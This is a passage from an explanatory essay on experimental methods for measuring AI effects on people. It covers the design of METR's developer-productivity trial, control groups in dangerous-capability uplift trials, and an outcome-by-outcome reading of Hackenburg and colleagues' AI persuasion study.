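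METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. These were probably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out would make the measured speed-up too small. Expectations had distorted developers' reports in the first trial, but in the second they affected which tasks were included, and timing the work can't correct for that.

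One remedy is to finalize the task list before developers learn about the random assignment, though they can still refuse to do the tasks. Another is to pay developers enough that they will accept working without AI. METR had cut the hourly pay from $150 to $50, which may have made recruitment harder.

### Trials of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability trial tests whether a model helps people do something harmful that they couldn't otherwise do, such as a step in making a biological weapon. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills. The control group usually has the internet and ordinary reference material, because a malicious person would have those anyway. Comparing people who use the AI with people who have no help at all would exaggerate the danger.

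Keeping AI out of the control group has become difficult. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants may have a chatbot on their phones. If control participants secretly use one, the two groups become more alike and the tested model looks safer. Researchers can prevent most of this by supervising computer use and recording the sites that participants visit.

Blinded experts can score each plan against a prewritten list of necessary steps, or check whether a practical procedure worked. Participants' confidence is worth recording, but it can't replace the score, as the developers in METR's study showed.

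Even a perfectly objective score depends on effort. Suppose that, if everyone tried their best, 30 of 100 people would succeed with web search and 40 of 100 with the AI. The true uplift is 10 percentage points. Expectations could change the result as follows:

| What happens | Search group | AI group | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries their best | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Some of the search group give up | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
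| Some of the AI group distrust good advice | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Both | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

In the last row, the errors cancel out, so the trial's result is correct by luck. Overconfidence in the AI can also reduce its measured uplift. Jones and colleagues' participants often accepted false answers from an AI, and a novice who follows a wrong instruction without checking it may fail at a task they could have worked out from a textbook.

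Overstating uplift may delay a harmless product, but understating it may lead a company to release a model that helps someone cause mass harm. A determined attacker would also keep going longer than a bored volunteer. It therefore makes sense to pay both groups well for success and to teach the AI group how to use the model. Researchers should also record how long people work and when they give up. If the search group stops much earlier, the difference in scores may reflect effort as well as the model.

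A third group can use a weaker model. If that model produces almost the same uplift, the new model adds little danger beyond it, although access to either could still be dangerous. Researchers can also tell some of the AI group that the model is excellent at such tasks and others that it often makes mistakes. Similar scores would suggest that the result doesn't depend much on the model's reputation. If the scores differ, a cautious safety decision should use the higher uplift, because a real user might believe the model is excellent.

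### Judging one study outcome by outcome

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study is useful here because its outcomes range from participants' opinions of their conversation partner to how much money they donated. In its final experiment, 2,888 people talked to an AI, a professional canvasser or a neutral chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The earlier experiments measured political opinions, and the researchers contacted participants again months later.

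| Outcome | Result | Could expectation have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the partner | AI higher than canvassers on all 14 questions about persuasive tactics | Quite possibly |
| Opinion straight after the chat | AI 14 points above a neutral chat | Partly |
| AI compared with elite debaters | AI 4.6 points ahead | Probably not much of it |
| Donations | AI 14.7 pence per person above canvassers | Unlikely to explain the gap |
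| Opinion 5 to 10 months later | AI 1.9 points above a neutral chat | Very unlikely |

The ratings are the weakest evidence. The questions covered seven different tactics, yet participants rated the AI higher on every one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on all of them. Someone who assumes that AI is knowledgeable could do the same.

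Demand effects could explain part of the 14 points, because people in the neutral chat had no persuader to please. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's similar experiment, 3.7 points equalled 0.15 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 25 points. On that scale, an explicit hint about a study's hypothesis, which has an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, would produce an effect of about 5 points and could explain around a third of the result. An unusually strong demand effect could explain more, but large online experiments have rarely found one.

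Demand effects can't easily explain why the AI beat the debaters, since both were obviously trying to persuade. But participants may have recognised the AI and deferred to it. When the researchers slowed the AI and limited it to short messages, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits also made the AI seem more human, which might have removed some of the deference. However, the drop in factual claims, from about 37 per conversation to about 12, is the more likely reason for the loss, because the label experiments suggest that knowing a message comes from an AI adds little persuasion.

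Participants donated real money, though never more than a pound. They may well have felt that they ought to give something after a conversation about a charity, but those who talked to a canvasser had the same reason to feel this. The canvasser group gave 6.6 pence more than the neutral group, while the AI group gave 21.3 pence more. The feeling would have to be much stronger in the AI group to produce that gap. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted, since neither group gave detectably more than the neutral group when asked again about four and a half months later.

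Opinions lasted a little better, though among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who only wanted to please the researchers wouldn't still hold the new opinion months later. That argument is convincing for the remaining 1.9 points, but the other 11 may have been real persuasion that wore off or agreement that people never meant, and the follow-up can't show which.
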